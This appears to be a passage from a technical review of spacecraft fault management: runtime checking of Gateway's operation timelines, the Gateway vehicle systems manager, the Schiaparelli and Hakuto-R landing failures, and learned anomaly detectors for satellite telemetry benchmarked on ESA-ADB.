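The tool treats start times, durations, resource use and command failures as random variables. Engineers choose a probability distribution for each and can add unlikely values they want to test. For example, a warm-up might take 9, 10 or 11 minutes, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. If an engineer adds a 2 per cent chance that it takes 40 minutes, the tool reduces the other probabilities to 24.5, 49 and 24.5 per cent so the total stays at 100 per cent.

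The tool then runs many Monte Carlo trials. In each trial, it draws random values for the variables and produces a chronological list of events, each labeled with its task.

R2U2 can't use this list directly because MLTL counts evenly spaced time steps. Suppose a heater switches on at second 0 and the next event is the tank becoming warm at second 600. If each event counted as one step, the tank would satisfy "eventually[0,2] warm", although it took ten minutes to warm rather than the two seconds allowed. Researchers at Iowa State University wrote a conversion to an evenly timed stream and proved it correct. R2U2 checks the converted stream against contracts the tool generates, and the tool traces each failed verdict back to a task in the timeline.

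Like other tests, random trials can miss rare combinations of events. If a contract fails only when two independent delays occur together, and each has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in a given trial, a thousand trials would have a 67 per cent chance of missing the failure.

The results can also be hard to read. According to Dabney and colleagues, a realistic timeline produces thousands of verdicts per trial. At 5,000 verdicts per trial, 1,000 trials would produce five million. Even if 99.9 per cent were "true", 5,000 would not be. Many of these might have the same cause, because one late task can delay everything that follows it.

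The team's reporting tools therefore focus on failed verdicts, showing trends and clusters and making isolated failures easy to see. A cluster may indicate a basic conflict in the timeline, while an isolated failure may be the only sign of a rare but dangerous combination. Someone still has to work out the cause, because the task in which a contract fails may not be the one that caused the delay. Dabney and colleagues list better displays as future work. In their presentation, they conclude that the method is workable, but they do not report how many flawed timelines it caught or compare it with other methods.

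### When the main engine is lost

A timeline that passed every check on the ground may still become impossible to carry out after a fault. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues describe a prototype VSM that could find the fault, work out its consequences and repair the plan.

The test case was an engine burn to change Gateway's orbit. The main engine needed four minutes, while a weaker backup set needed an hour. Two independent control paths led to the main engine, each with a power switch and a controller card. An open switch was a transient fault that the VSM could correct by closing the switch, but a failed card was a permanent fault.

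The diagnosis program used a table that showed which tests could reveal which faults. If a test passed, the program ruled out every fault that the test could have revealed. For example, if a pump did not turn but both power tests passed, the program ruled out the power supply and the power distribution unit, which left a mechanical failure of the pump. This reasoning is easy to follow, but if a faulty test passes when it should fail, the program will rule out the fault that actually occurred.

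Another program determined how each fault affected the mission. If the engine lost one control path, it had no redundancy but the burn could still go ahead, while losing both made it unusable. The prototype tried up to three times to correct a fault before treating it as permanent. It also waited for the readings to settle, because two open switches could briefly look like the loss of the engine.

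| Fault | Consequence | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A switch opens, then closes on command | no lasting loss | none |
| One controller card fails | the engine loses its redundancy | none |
| Both cards fail more than 20 minutes before ignition | the main engine is lost | use the backup engines and cancel the step that turns off the main engine's heaters |
| Both cards fail in the last 20 minutes | the main engine is lost | use the backup engines and extend the heater step, which has already begun |

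The longer burn also affected tasks many hours later. The burn and two of the later payload tasks each had to take place during a "thermal excursion", and these periods had to be at least ten hours apart, so moving the first period delayed the second. The first payload task could then no longer both precede the second task and take place while a 70-metre antenna on Earth was in view. In one scenario, the engineers had prioritised the order of the tasks, so the planner kept it and cancelled a data transmission that needed the antenna.

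An engineer could explain that cancellation by tracing it back through the antenna, the order of the tasks, the longer burn and the lost engine to the two failed cards. The trace explains the action as well as the fault, and it includes a decision people had made beforehand that the order mattered more than the transmission.

The prototype correctly distinguished transient from permanent faults and produced a suitable plan in all seven scenarios. The scenarios were favourable, though, because the engineers designed the model so that the tests could always identify a unique fault, assumed that no test result would be unknown, and never let the backup engines fail. Aaseng and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much harder to prepare a recovery procedure for every set of faults that the tests could not distinguish. They suggest instead choosing a response according to which ability the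 craft has lost. The VSM could then act without knowing the exact fault, as Remote Agent did when it could not tell which of two thruster valves had stuck.

### After the pause

On 24 March 2026, NASA announced that it intended to pause Gateway "in its current form" and concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface. According to The Space Review, Carlos Garcia-Galan, a former Gateway manager who now runs the Moon Base programme, said Gateway was still relevant to later exploration but not necessary for NASA's main objectives.

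Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was dealing with corrosion throughout the main structure of the habitat module, HALO, when NASA ordered it to stop work in April. The company had predicted delivery in July 2028. NASA's inspector general projected July 2031 and estimated that Gateway could not have begun operating before 2032.

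In August, NASA and Northrop Grumman announced that they would use HALO's technology in three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. The other initial module, which would have supplied power and propulsion, is becoming the body of SR-1 Freedom, a spacecraft that will test nuclear electric propulsion. NASA (2026) announced on 24 November that it had settled the spacecraft's main design elements, and it plans to launch it in late 2028.

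The future of the VSM's software is less clear. Its developers were still presenting new work in the week of the pause. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. The developers had little time left to change the flight software, so they used its planner to combine simple existing behaviours into a more complex response.

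*NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon base* (Dinner, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman includes autonomy among the technologies it will adapt from HALO. That may not include the VSM, which a NASA team developed to manage the whole station. If engineers reuse the VSM's contracts on the lunar surface, they will have to recheck every assumption. For example, a power contract that works in orbit may fail during the weeks-long lunar night.

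## Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R: landers lost with their checks running

Gateway's contracts mostly specified what each part of the station could assume about the others. A lander's software also relies on assumptions about the ground, the atmosphere and its own sensors. Wrong assumptions of this kind destroyed ESA's Schiaparelli on Mars in October 2016 and Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander from the Japanese company ispace, on the Moon in April 2023. Both landers had fault protection that compared a distance sensor's readings with the computer's own estimates. The sensor was right in both cases, but engineers had designed the software to treat a disagreement as a probable sensor fault.

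### From a saturated sensor to a negative altitude

ESA built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. Its inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured rotation and acceleration, and its computer added up the rotation to track the craft's attitude, the direction it was pointing. A radar measured the distance to the ground during the last part of the descent.

In *EXOMARS 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports the findings of the inquiry he chaired as ESA's Inspector General. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the craft began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. It briefly rotated faster than the IMU could measure. In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) put the IMU's limit at about 187.5 degrees a second and report that it was saturated for one second.

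During that second, the computer calculated attitude as if the craft were turning steadily at the limit, which gave a total rotation of 187.5 degrees. The craft was actually swinging back and forth, so much of its rotation cancelled out. The estimated attitude ended up about 165 degrees wrong, which put the craft nearly upside down in the computer's calculations. The engineers had expected the IMU's saturation flag to last only 15 milliseconds. Over that time, the same calculation would have added less than three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

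The error had no effect on the descent until the radar came on 55 seconds later. The radar measures distance along its beam, so the computer has to correct for the craft's tilt:

altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

At 14:46:38 the central beam measured 4,764 metres. The craft was hanging about 5 degrees from vertical, so its altitude was about 4,750 metres. With an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, the same distance gives an altitude of −4,602 metres.

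A consistency check compared the changes in altitude and speed measured by the radar with those calculated from the IMU. They disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar because the craft could not land without it. It combined the radar's correct distances with the wrong attitude estimate.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute, and the IMU saturates about a second later. |
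| 14:46:19 | The radar comes on. |
| 14:46:46 | The five-second limit runs out, and the software starts to use the radar. |
| 14:46:49 | The craft releases its parachute and back shell. |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start. |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground. |
| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 metres a second. |

The computer released the parachute because the estimated altitude was below the release limit. It stopped the thrusters because the craft's estimated energy, which combines altitude and speed, was below another limit. At 75 metres a second and an estimated altitude of −3.6 kilometres, the craft's energy would be about −10,500 joules per kilogram, compared with about +16,500 at its true altitude. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

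### The missing plausibility check

Nothing on board checked whether the altitude made sense. The simplest check would be this rule, with M as the last time step of the descent:

always[0,M] (radar in range implies altitude at least zero).

A check that the altitude was positive would have failed as soon as Schiaparelli's computer calculated an altitude from the radar, up to 30 seconds before the parachute release. The failure would also have shown that the attitude estimate was wrong. The distance measured by radar is always positive, so the calculated altitude can be negative only if the estimated tilt is more than 90 degrees. But a craft that had really tilted that far would have pointed its radar at the sky and received no echo from the ground.

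The inquiry recommended this check on the sign of the altitude and several others. For example, the software could check for impossible changes in altitude, such as a drop from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second, and could compare the descent with the timeline planned before the flight.

The engineers had left out such checks because they had considered only radar failures and did not expect the IMU to saturate. Their simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees a second, but the parachute model ignored how a canopy's area oscillates at supersonic speed. When JPL ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, many runs exceeded the IMU's limit. The test bench could not have exposed the problem either, because engineers could not feed simulated motion into its IMU. Tolker-Nielsen also describes a constant shortage of money and a fixed launch date, which encouraged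 shortcuts in fault protection.

### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

Hakuto-R's computer also estimated the lander's altitude from an IMU, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two values agreed during the first part of the descent. Then the lander flew over the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

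The software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from the estimate. ispace (2023) says the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed. At the rim it rejected a correct reading, and the lander ignored the rangefinder from then on. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre a second at an estimated altitude of zero, when it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface.

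At that speed, the lander would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground, but its fuel ran out long before then and it fell. A fall of 5 kilometres in the Moon's gravity takes about 79 seconds and ends at 127 metres a second, which is consistent with SpaceNews's report of more than 100 metres a second.

The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres. The company did not explain the rest in its announcement, although an IMU-based estimate tends to drift when no other sensor corrects it.

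### The late change of landing site

ispace originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. On a plain, a sudden jump of 3 kilometres almost certainly means that the rangefinder has failed, so the filter was a sensible precaution there. At Atlas, a working rangefinder had to produce such a jump.

ispace chose Atlas as the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, at which engineers settle a spacecraft's detailed design. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, dates the choice to a month before the December 2022 launch, while Quartz says only that it came months before. ispace's many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Asked whether the lander could have reached the surface at the original site, the company's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, called the question hypothetical but said the lander might have had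 a chance.

The American company Draper had written the landing software. Ujiie did not blame Draper for the crash, because ispace had set the requirements.

### Rules that both landers obeyed

Hakuto-R's filter can be written in MLTL as

always[0,M] (gap too large implies reading rejected),

where the gap is the difference between the measured and the estimated altitude. Suppose "too large" means more than 1 kilometre. The table shows what a monitor would have reported. Its last row uses ispace's figures, and the rest are invented.

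| Moment | Estimated altitude | Measured altitude | Gap | Reading | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rim | 12.0 km | 12.1 km | 0.1 km | used | satisfied |
| Just after the rim | 11.8 km | 14.9 km | 3.1 km | rejected | satisfied |
| Planned landing time | 0 km | 5 km | 5 km | rejected | satisfied |

A monitor would have detected no violation before the crash. The lander would also have satisfied a second rule, that it must be moving at less than 1 metre a second when its estimated altitude reaches zero.

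Schiaparelli's consistency check becomes, with one sample a second,

always[0,M] ((always[0,5] mismatch) implies eventually[0,6] radar in use).

This means if the radar and the IMU disagree at six samples in a row, spanning five seconds, the software must use the radar by the next sample. The software did so. The check correctly detected an inconsistency, but the engineers had chosen a response that did not use that information.

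### A cross-check for Schiaparelli

The rule about negative altitudes detects an attitude error only if the error puts the craft's estimated orientation past horizontal. An attitude error of 60 degrees would halve the estimated altitude without changing its sign. A better check would calculate the tilt a second time, from the radar alone.

The radar had four beams that pointed in different directions. On flat ground, a craft that hangs straight down measures the same distance along each of the three outer beams, and a tilted craft does not. Aboudan and colleagues used this to work out the tilt after the flight, by finding the plane that best fitted all four distances. They obtained 20.5 degrees at 14:46:28 and 4.9 degrees ten seconds later. The same calculation on board would allow this rule:

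always[0,M] not always[0,2] (the two tilts differ by more than 45 degrees).

The rule fails only if the tilts differ at three samples in a row.

Wind is the most obvious source of false alarms. Aboudan and colleagues found that wind probably tilted the craft 22 to 28 degrees from vertical for part of the descent. A 20-degree tilt limit would have raised an alarm then, even with a perfect attitude estimate. The comparison would not have, because a real tilt appears in both calculations. Sloping ground affects the comparison because the radar measures tilt relative to the surface, but a 15-degree slope adds at most 15 degrees to the difference. Schiaparelli's error would have produced a difference of more than 100 degrees even in the strongest wind.

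However, the evidence for this check is thin, because the telemetry contains only two usable sets of four distances, both from flat terrain. An alarm alone would not have landed the craft. The investigators believed that the software could have used the radar to find the vertical again and perhaps landed safely, but this would have required a backup mode that nobody had written.

### A cross-check for Hakuto-R

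Simply removing Hakuto-R's filter would be a mistake. ispace lost its second lander in June 2025, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. It gave no altitude reading until the craft was less than half a mile (800 metres) from the ground, according to *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025).

The software therefore needs a way to tell a cliff from a broken sensor. One option is to look at what happens after the jump. When a lander passes a rim and continues over level ground, the measured altitude falls at the same rate as the estimate, so the gap between them stays the same. The readings of many broken sensors would not follow the descent in this way. The software could call the gap steady if it changes by less than 10 metres in a second, and follow this rule:

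always[0,M] ((always[0,10] gap steady) implies eventually[0,11] rangefinder in use).

Here is how the rule handles five invented cases, each of which begins with a jump of 3 kilometres.

| After the jump | Change in the gap per second | Rangefinder | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lander flies over level ground | about 0 m | back in use | yes |
| The reading is stuck, and the lander is descending at 40 m/s | 40 m | still rejected | yes |
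| The reading is stuck, and the lander is descending at 1 m/s | 1 m | back in use | no |
| Every reading is 3 km too high | about 0 m | back in use | no |
| The lander crosses a 1-in-5 slope at 100 m/s | 20 m | still rejected | no |

The last case is a false alarm like the one that destroyed Hakuto-R, though it would end when the lander reached flatter ground. A looser limit would cause fewer false alarms on slopes but would let more faulty readings through. Engineers can avoid the third case by applying the rule only while the lander is descending quickly.

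To deal with the fourth case, the software needs information from outside the lander, such as an elevation map. At Atlas, the map would show a drop of about 3 kilometres near where the reading jumped. A faulty sensor would be unlikely to produce an error that matched the drop in both size and location. But the software would have to allow for uncertainty about the lander's position, because near a cliff an error of a kilometre could place the lander on the wrong side of it on the map.

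A last safeguard could check for touchdown. If the estimated altitude is zero but the legs have not touched anything within, say, 30 seconds, the estimate is probably wrong. False alarms would do little harm if the lander responded only by consulting the rangefinder again, since near the ground the reading would confirm that it was almost down. But on Hakuto-R this check would have come very late, and the lander might not have had enough fuel left to descend another 5 kilometres.

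### Broken rules and wrong rules

Remote Agent's deadlock and Nova Somnium's open brakes were violations, meaning that the system did something its engineers had ruled out. Hakuto-R's rule was wrong about the Moon's terrain, so software that followed it perfectly would still have crashed the lander. Proving that the code matched the rule would not have helped. A tool such as FRET would not have helped either, because it makes a requirement precise but does not check whether the requirement suits a particular crater.

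Schiaparelli is a less clear-cut case. The inquiry found that its software "performed as expected", and reproduced a mistake about the sign of the rotation that came from an incomplete requirement. Tests after the flight showed that this mistake made no difference. But the IMU did not behave as the engineers believed it would. They had no record of how long its saturation flag lasted because nobody had measured it when they accepted the unit.

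An assume-guarantee contract could have exposed that error. It would assume that the flag clears within 15 milliseconds and guarantee that the attitude is accurate. A monitor that sampled the flag often enough would have reported the contract as inactive when the parachute opened, almost a minute before the radar came on. The software could then have treated the attitude as unreliable.

Hakuto-R's filter depended on the assumption that the ground never drops by more than the filter's limit between readings. An onboard monitor could not have checked this with the lander's sensors alone, because only the rangefinder could detect a drop. Engineers on Earth could easily have checked it against a map of the new route. Writing such an assumption down lets others see what to recheck when someone changes the landing site.

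### What the landers could explain, and what investigators added

With suitable reporting software, Schiaparelli could have reported a correct reason for each action. It used the radar because the five-second limit had run out, released the parachute because the altitude was below one limit, and stopped the thrusters because the energy was below another. None of these reasons involves the attitude, which was the problem.

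Hakuto-R's explanation would have been worse, because it would have attributed the problem to a working rangefinder. A large gap between the measured and estimated altitude can mean that either the sensor or the estimate is wrong, but the filter treated it only as a sensor error.

Investigators could consider explanations that the engineers had left out of the software. They first asked whether Schiaparelli's IMU had broken. The unit sat away from the craft's centre of gravity, so its accelerometers also registered the rotation, and their readings matched those of the rotation sensors. Further tests showed that the same type of unit worked normally under sudden, violent motion. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that engineers had reproduced the failure in simulations by November 2016.

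The accelerometer and radar data were on board during the descent, and better software could have used them. Other evidence existed only on Earth: JPL's experience with supersonic parachutes, orbital images of both crash sites, and the projects' own records. Investigators could learn only from those records that nobody had measured the saturation flag and that ispace had changed the landing site after the design review.

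The investigators also had time: about six months for the Schiaparelli inquiry and one month for ispace's analysis. Aboudan and colleagues calculated 10,000 possible trajectories and kept those that fitted the known events. After they used the radar data to correct it further, their reconstruction matched the measured distances to within 150 metres.

Investigators had only a small part of the flight data. Schiaparelli sent just 8 kilobits a second during the descent and stored the rest to transmit after landing, so the crash destroyed most of it. The inquiry recommended that engineers choose the live telemetry separately for each phase of a landing, based on what investigators would need to know if that phase went wrong.

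## Learned anomaly detectors for satellite telemetry

Engineers train a learned detector on recorded telemetry, and it raises an alarm when new telemetry differs too much from the normal behaviour in the recordings. They don't need to list the failures they expect, whereas the engineers of Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R wrote checks for expected failures.

Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, explain why operators want learned detectors. A satellite can have thousands of telemetry channels. Mission control software usually raises an alarm when a reading leaves its limits or matches a known fault pattern. Engineers look for subtler anomalies by hand, which is expensive and error-prone. These limits also go out of date, because normal readings shift as components age and the satellite changes mode.

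### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

Many learned detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the input from them. The network is trained to reconstruct normal telemetry accurately, and with so few numbers it has to use regular relationships between readings. When one of those relationships breaks, the reconstruction gets worse. The detector raises an alarm if the error, usually the average squared difference between input and reconstruction, exceeds a threshold.

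For example, suppose an autoencoder monitors a reaction wheel's speed and motor current, scaled so that in normal operation they are equal and stay between 0 and 3. It then only has to store their average, which it uses as the reconstruction of both. The threshold is 0.1.

| Case | Speed | Current | Stored number | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| Normal, with some noise | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.01 | no |
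| Friction in a bearing | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| Both readings far too high | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | no |

Friction doubles the current, but both readings stay within their limits, so a limit check would miss it. In the last case, only a limit check would detect the problem, because the two readings are still equal. A real network often reconstructs such unfamiliar values badly, but this isn't guaranteed.

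Other learned detectors forecast the next reading and flag large forecast errors. Supervised detectors train on examples that people have labelled as normal or anomalous.

### ESA's benchmark

Researchers have proposed well over a hundred algorithms for detecting anomalies in this kind of data, but it is hard to tell which work best on satellites because missions produce few anomalies and many public test datasets are flawed. ESA therefore worked with Airbus and KP Labs on ESA-ADB, a benchmark that uses real telemetry from two missions.

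| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of recording | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels to check for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |

Spacecraft engineers and machine learning specialists labelled the events by hand, separately for each channel. A rare nominal event is unusual but expected, such as a manoeuvre, a calibration or a commanded reset, whereas an uncommanded reset is an anomaly.

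ESA disguised the missions, dates and channel names in the benchmark to protect sensitive information. Researchers therefore can't use their knowledge of physics, for example by expecting more anomalies when the Sun is active. They also can't judge whether an explanation of an alarm makes physical sense, so the benchmark is much better suited to testing detection than diagnosis.

### Precision, recall and F0.5

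Suppose a recording contains 16 events, and a detector raises ten alarms, of which eight each match a different event. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8/10 = 0.8. Recall (R) is the share of events that the detector finds, here 8/16 = 0.5. The F0.5 score combines them but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

In this example, F0.5 is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. If precision were 0.5 and recall 0.8, it would be only 0.54.

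False alarms count more than missed anomalies because engineers have to investigate each false alarm, and a satellite's ordinary fault protection may still handle an anomaly the detector misses. This weighting would suit a habitat less well because a missed fault there could harm the crew.

If only events were counted, a detector could also score well by raising a single alarm for the whole mission, since that alarm would overlap with every event and there would be no separate false alarms. ESA-ADB therefore lowers a detector's precision according to the share of normal samples it wrongly flags.

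In the first results, scores depended heavily on the data. A fairly simple method scored 0.949 on a small set of Mission 2 channels, but most events in that set were planned and caused large, sudden changes. None of the algorithms could explicitly distinguish planned events from anomalies, and none accurately identified nine real anomalies among Mission 2's many planned events.

### Results from 2026

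Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, investigated whether a detector could fit on a small satellite's computer. Their forecasting network scored 0.927 on six channels of Mission 1. They then trained more than 50 variants and chose one that balanced accuracy against computation. It scored 0.888 and needed 59 kilobytes of working memory, down from about 2,000. Its precision was 0.999, but it missed 38 per cent of the events.

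A typical CubeSat computer has 16 megabytes of working memory, and the smaller network would use 0.36 per cent of it. The team estimated this figure with a profiling tool and did not run the network on such a computer. The detector also needs additional computation to calculate its threshold from batches of readings.

*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, July 2026) compared three supervised neural networks with two statistical methods that need no labels. The best network on all channels of Mission 1, which learns how much weight to give each related channel, scored 0.781 there but only 0.172 on all channels of Mission 2. The best score on Mission 2 was 0.279, from a network that raised about three false alarms for every correct one.

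These results need some caution. One network's figures for all channels of Mission 1 are identical to its figures for a small set of channels from Mission 2, which is probably a copying error. Several F0.5 scores for the statistical methods don't follow from the precision and recall printed beside them. The accuracy figures for the neural networks don't match the study's event-based formula. For the best network on Mission 1, the formula gives 0.56, but the table gives 0.98. Nguyen and colleagues may have scored the networks by sample instead of by event.

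*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that needs neither labels nor years of recordings. Each month, the detector trains on the previous month's telemetry. For Mission 1, it uses an autoencoder that compresses 64 consecutive samples into 16 numbers. For Mission 2, it groups telemetry into clusters and flags samples that are far from any cluster or have few close neighbours. It sets the threshold by fitting a curve to the highest training scores, aiming for about 1 per cent of such scores to exceed it.

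The method scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, but its false alarm rates differed widely. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of normal samples on Mission 1, equivalent to 33 minutes a day, and 19.9 per cent on Mission 2, or nearly five hours a day. Normal behaviour on Mission 2 may have changed too much from one month to the next. The detector also merges alarms less than six hours apart, which may have marked much of the normal telemetry between them as anomalous.

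Alcarria and colleagues analysed each mission's complete recording to choose the type of detector, though not to set thresholds. Engineers with a new satellite would have no such recording. The team suggests starting with generic detectors and choosing a model once enough telemetry has accumulated, but generic models performed poorly in its early experiments.

The studies' test conditions differ in several ways:

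| Study | Telemetry | F0.5 | Training and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 0.786 | first half of the mission, corrected precision |
| Goetze and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 0.927, or 0.888 after shrinking | benchmark's training data, slightly early alarms count as correct |
| Nguyen and colleagues | all channels | 0.781 and 0.279 | labelled first half of each mission, uncorrected precision |
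| Alcarria and colleagues | all channels | 0.700 and 0.698 | previous month without labels, corrected precision |

The first two rows are the most comparable because both teams used the same six channels and the benchmark's own score, though the allowance for early alarms may have helped Goetze and colleagues. The scores of 0.781 and 0.700 on Mission 1 do not show that labels improve detection, because the two teams also trained on different amounts of data and calculated precision differently. The much higher score of the method without labels on Mission 2 is also inconclusive.

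### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

When a learned detector raises an alarm, it can list the channels with the largest errors as an explanation. In the bearing example, speed and current both have an error of 0.5, so the list can't show that current is the abnormal channel.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what made the detector raise the alarm. Engineers can test this by replacing the suspected reading with a normal one and running the detector again. If they reduce the current from 2.0 to 1.0, the error drops to zero and the alarm disappears. But the same happens if they raise the speed from 1.0 to 2.0. An explanation that blames either reading would therefore be faithful to the detector, but only the current points to the friction.

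ESA-ADB can test whether a detector identifies the affected channels. Kotowski and colleagues tried Telemanom, a forecasting detector first used on NASA telemetry, with and without a step that discards weaker detections. On six channels of Mission 1, this step raised precision from 0.148 to 0.999. However, the average share of affected channels that Telemanom identified fell from 74 to 28 per cent, partly because it missed more events. Operators would receive far fewer false alarms but less information about where to look.

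Whether an explanation is useful requires a test with people, such as the experiments with the astronaut assistant Daphne described later.

### Peepholes into an autoencoder

In April 2026, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues published a method for describing what an autoencoder has detected (*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*). They trained the autoencoder on normal telemetry from the four reaction wheels of an ESA Earth observation satellite. Each wheel has four channels, and the network processes 16 samples from all 16 channels at a time.

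The network's compressed form has 256 numbers, as many as the input, so its size alone doesn't force the network to discard anything. The network still detected artificial faults almost perfectly, but the team had given these faults as much energy as the normal signal. A slowly wearing bearing would produce a much weaker disturbance at first, and the team names slow degradation as a weakness of ordinary threshold checks. The team also set the threshold so that fewer than one in 1,000 normal windows would trigger an alarm. With one window a minute, this could still mean a false alarm on most days.

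After an alarm, a second program examines the layer that produces the compressed form:

1. It reduces the layer's input to 50 numbers that preserve as much as possible of what the layer does with it.
2. It calculates how likely these numbers are to belong to each of 50 clusters.
3. It converts the cluster probabilities into probabilities for known types of disturbance, using a table built from labelled examples.

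Suppose an alarm has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to cluster A and a 20 per cent chance of belonging to cluster B. In the labelled examples, 90 per cent of cluster A and 30 per cent of cluster B were sudden steps, and the rest were noise. The probability of a step is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which leaves 0.22 for noise. The team calls this list of probabilities a peephole. With a different table, the program can estimate which wheel is responsible.

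The peephole identified most types of disturbance when the team disturbed all 16 channels, but it was less accurate when they disturbed only one wheel. For spikes and noise, it usually identified the right wheel. For the other three types, it tended to pick the first wheel, whichever one the team had disturbed. Capelli and colleagues attribute this bias to the autoencoder, but the autoencoder detected disturbances on single wheels almost perfectly, so the bias could also come from the later steps. The experiments do not separate the two possibilities.

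The peephole also has no category for a disturbance that matches none of the examples. Its probabilities for the five known types always add up to 100 per cent, so an unforeseen fault would look like one of them or a mixture. Livingstone, by contrast, had an "unknown" mode. Even a correct label describes only the shape of the data. A step, for example, could come from a failing motor, a bad sensor or a new operating mode.

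The peephole uses the autoencoder's own calculations, but it may not faithfully explain the alarm, which depends on the reconstruction error that the network produces in later layers the peephole does not use. Capelli and colleagues did not test whether removing the disturbance identified by the peephole would also remove the alarm, and they report no test with operators. They show one real anomaly, for which the peephole indicated a constant offset or a step, and the telemetry had that shape.

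### Temperature alerts for a narrow downlink

*Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Phillips, June 2026), a Delft University of Technology thesis, describes a simpler detector for Delfi Twin, a small satellite mission. The mission can send little data to Earth, so each alert must contain enough evidence for operators to decide what to investigate first.

Phillips did not use a neural network. The detector predicts each temperature from a curve that describes its normal rise and fall during an orbit, with a small seasonal adjustment. Every 15 seconds, it subtracts the prediction from the reading and divides the difference by its normal spread. The result, z, triggers a warning if it is above 3 or below −3. To detect smaller but lasting deviations, the detector also keeps a running sum:

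new sum = max(0, old sum + z − 0.25)

It triggers a warning if this sum exceeds 4. A second sum does the same for readings that are too cold. An alert starts when two of the last three samples triggered a warning, and it normally ends after three quiet samples in a row.

The alert contains:

- the affected temperature sensor and the time of the event;
- whether the reading was too hot or too cold, and by how much;
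- which checks triggered the alert and which others did so later;
- whether the readings returned to normal or the data stopped.

The satellite sends these alerts as compact numbers and codes, which ground software can turn into a readable message. Phillips calls the alerts "detector-faithful" because they contain only values the detector produced. A programming error could still make them wrong, so Phillips developed a procedure for comparing alerts from a test board with those from a reference program.

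The alert deliberately leaves the cause for people on Earth to work out.

On simulated telemetry, the detector found all 36 events, including heater failures, overheating components and telemetry errors. It ran on a real microcontroller with less than 4 kilobytes of working memory. But the simulation used the same temperature curves as the detector, so the predictions were probably better than they would be in orbit.

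Small, persistent prediction errors can cause lasting alerts about healthy equipment. Suppose the battery is always 0.23 °C warmer than predicted, which is 1.25 times the normal spread. If we ignore other variation, the running sum grows by 1 with every sample and exceeds 4 at the fifth, one minute after the first. The next sample starts an alert that does not end. The alert would be faithful, because the battery is warmer than predicted, but it would direct attention to the healthy battery instead of the wrong prediction. Hakuto-R's filter similarly treated a working sensor as faulty when the estimate was wrong.

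Phillips found that small, lasting errors produced persistent false alerts. Slowly and automatically correcting the predictions removed nearly all of these alerts in tests, but the correction could also adapt to a developing fault as if it were normal. Phillips therefore limited the correction for any single sensor to 0.5 °C and paused it during large deviations.

Phillips also tried the method on real telemetry from the CubeSat FUNcube-1. Those recordings have no labels, so they can't show how many faults the detector would find or miss. The thesis lists the operators' workflow among the things that still need validation.

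### Learned detectors compared with written rules

Learned detectors are attractive mainly because they can catch faults nobody thought of, like the bearing friction that leaves every reading within its limits. The evidence so far is mixed. Strong artificial faults are easy to detect, but the real anomalies of Mission 2 proved much harder. Supervised detectors learn from past anomalies, so they may miss new kinds.

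Learned detectors also need recordings of normal behaviour, which a lander on its first flight does not have. Engineers would have had to train a detector for Schiaparelli on simulations, which would have contained the same mistake about the parachute. A detector trained on landings over plains would probably have flagged the crater rim under Hakuto-R as a sensor fault, as the filter did.

Retraining helps with gradual changes, but it carries the same risk as Phillips's correction. If a bearing wears out over a year, a detector retrained monthly may treat each stage of the wear as normal, whereas a written limit stays the same unless engineers change it.

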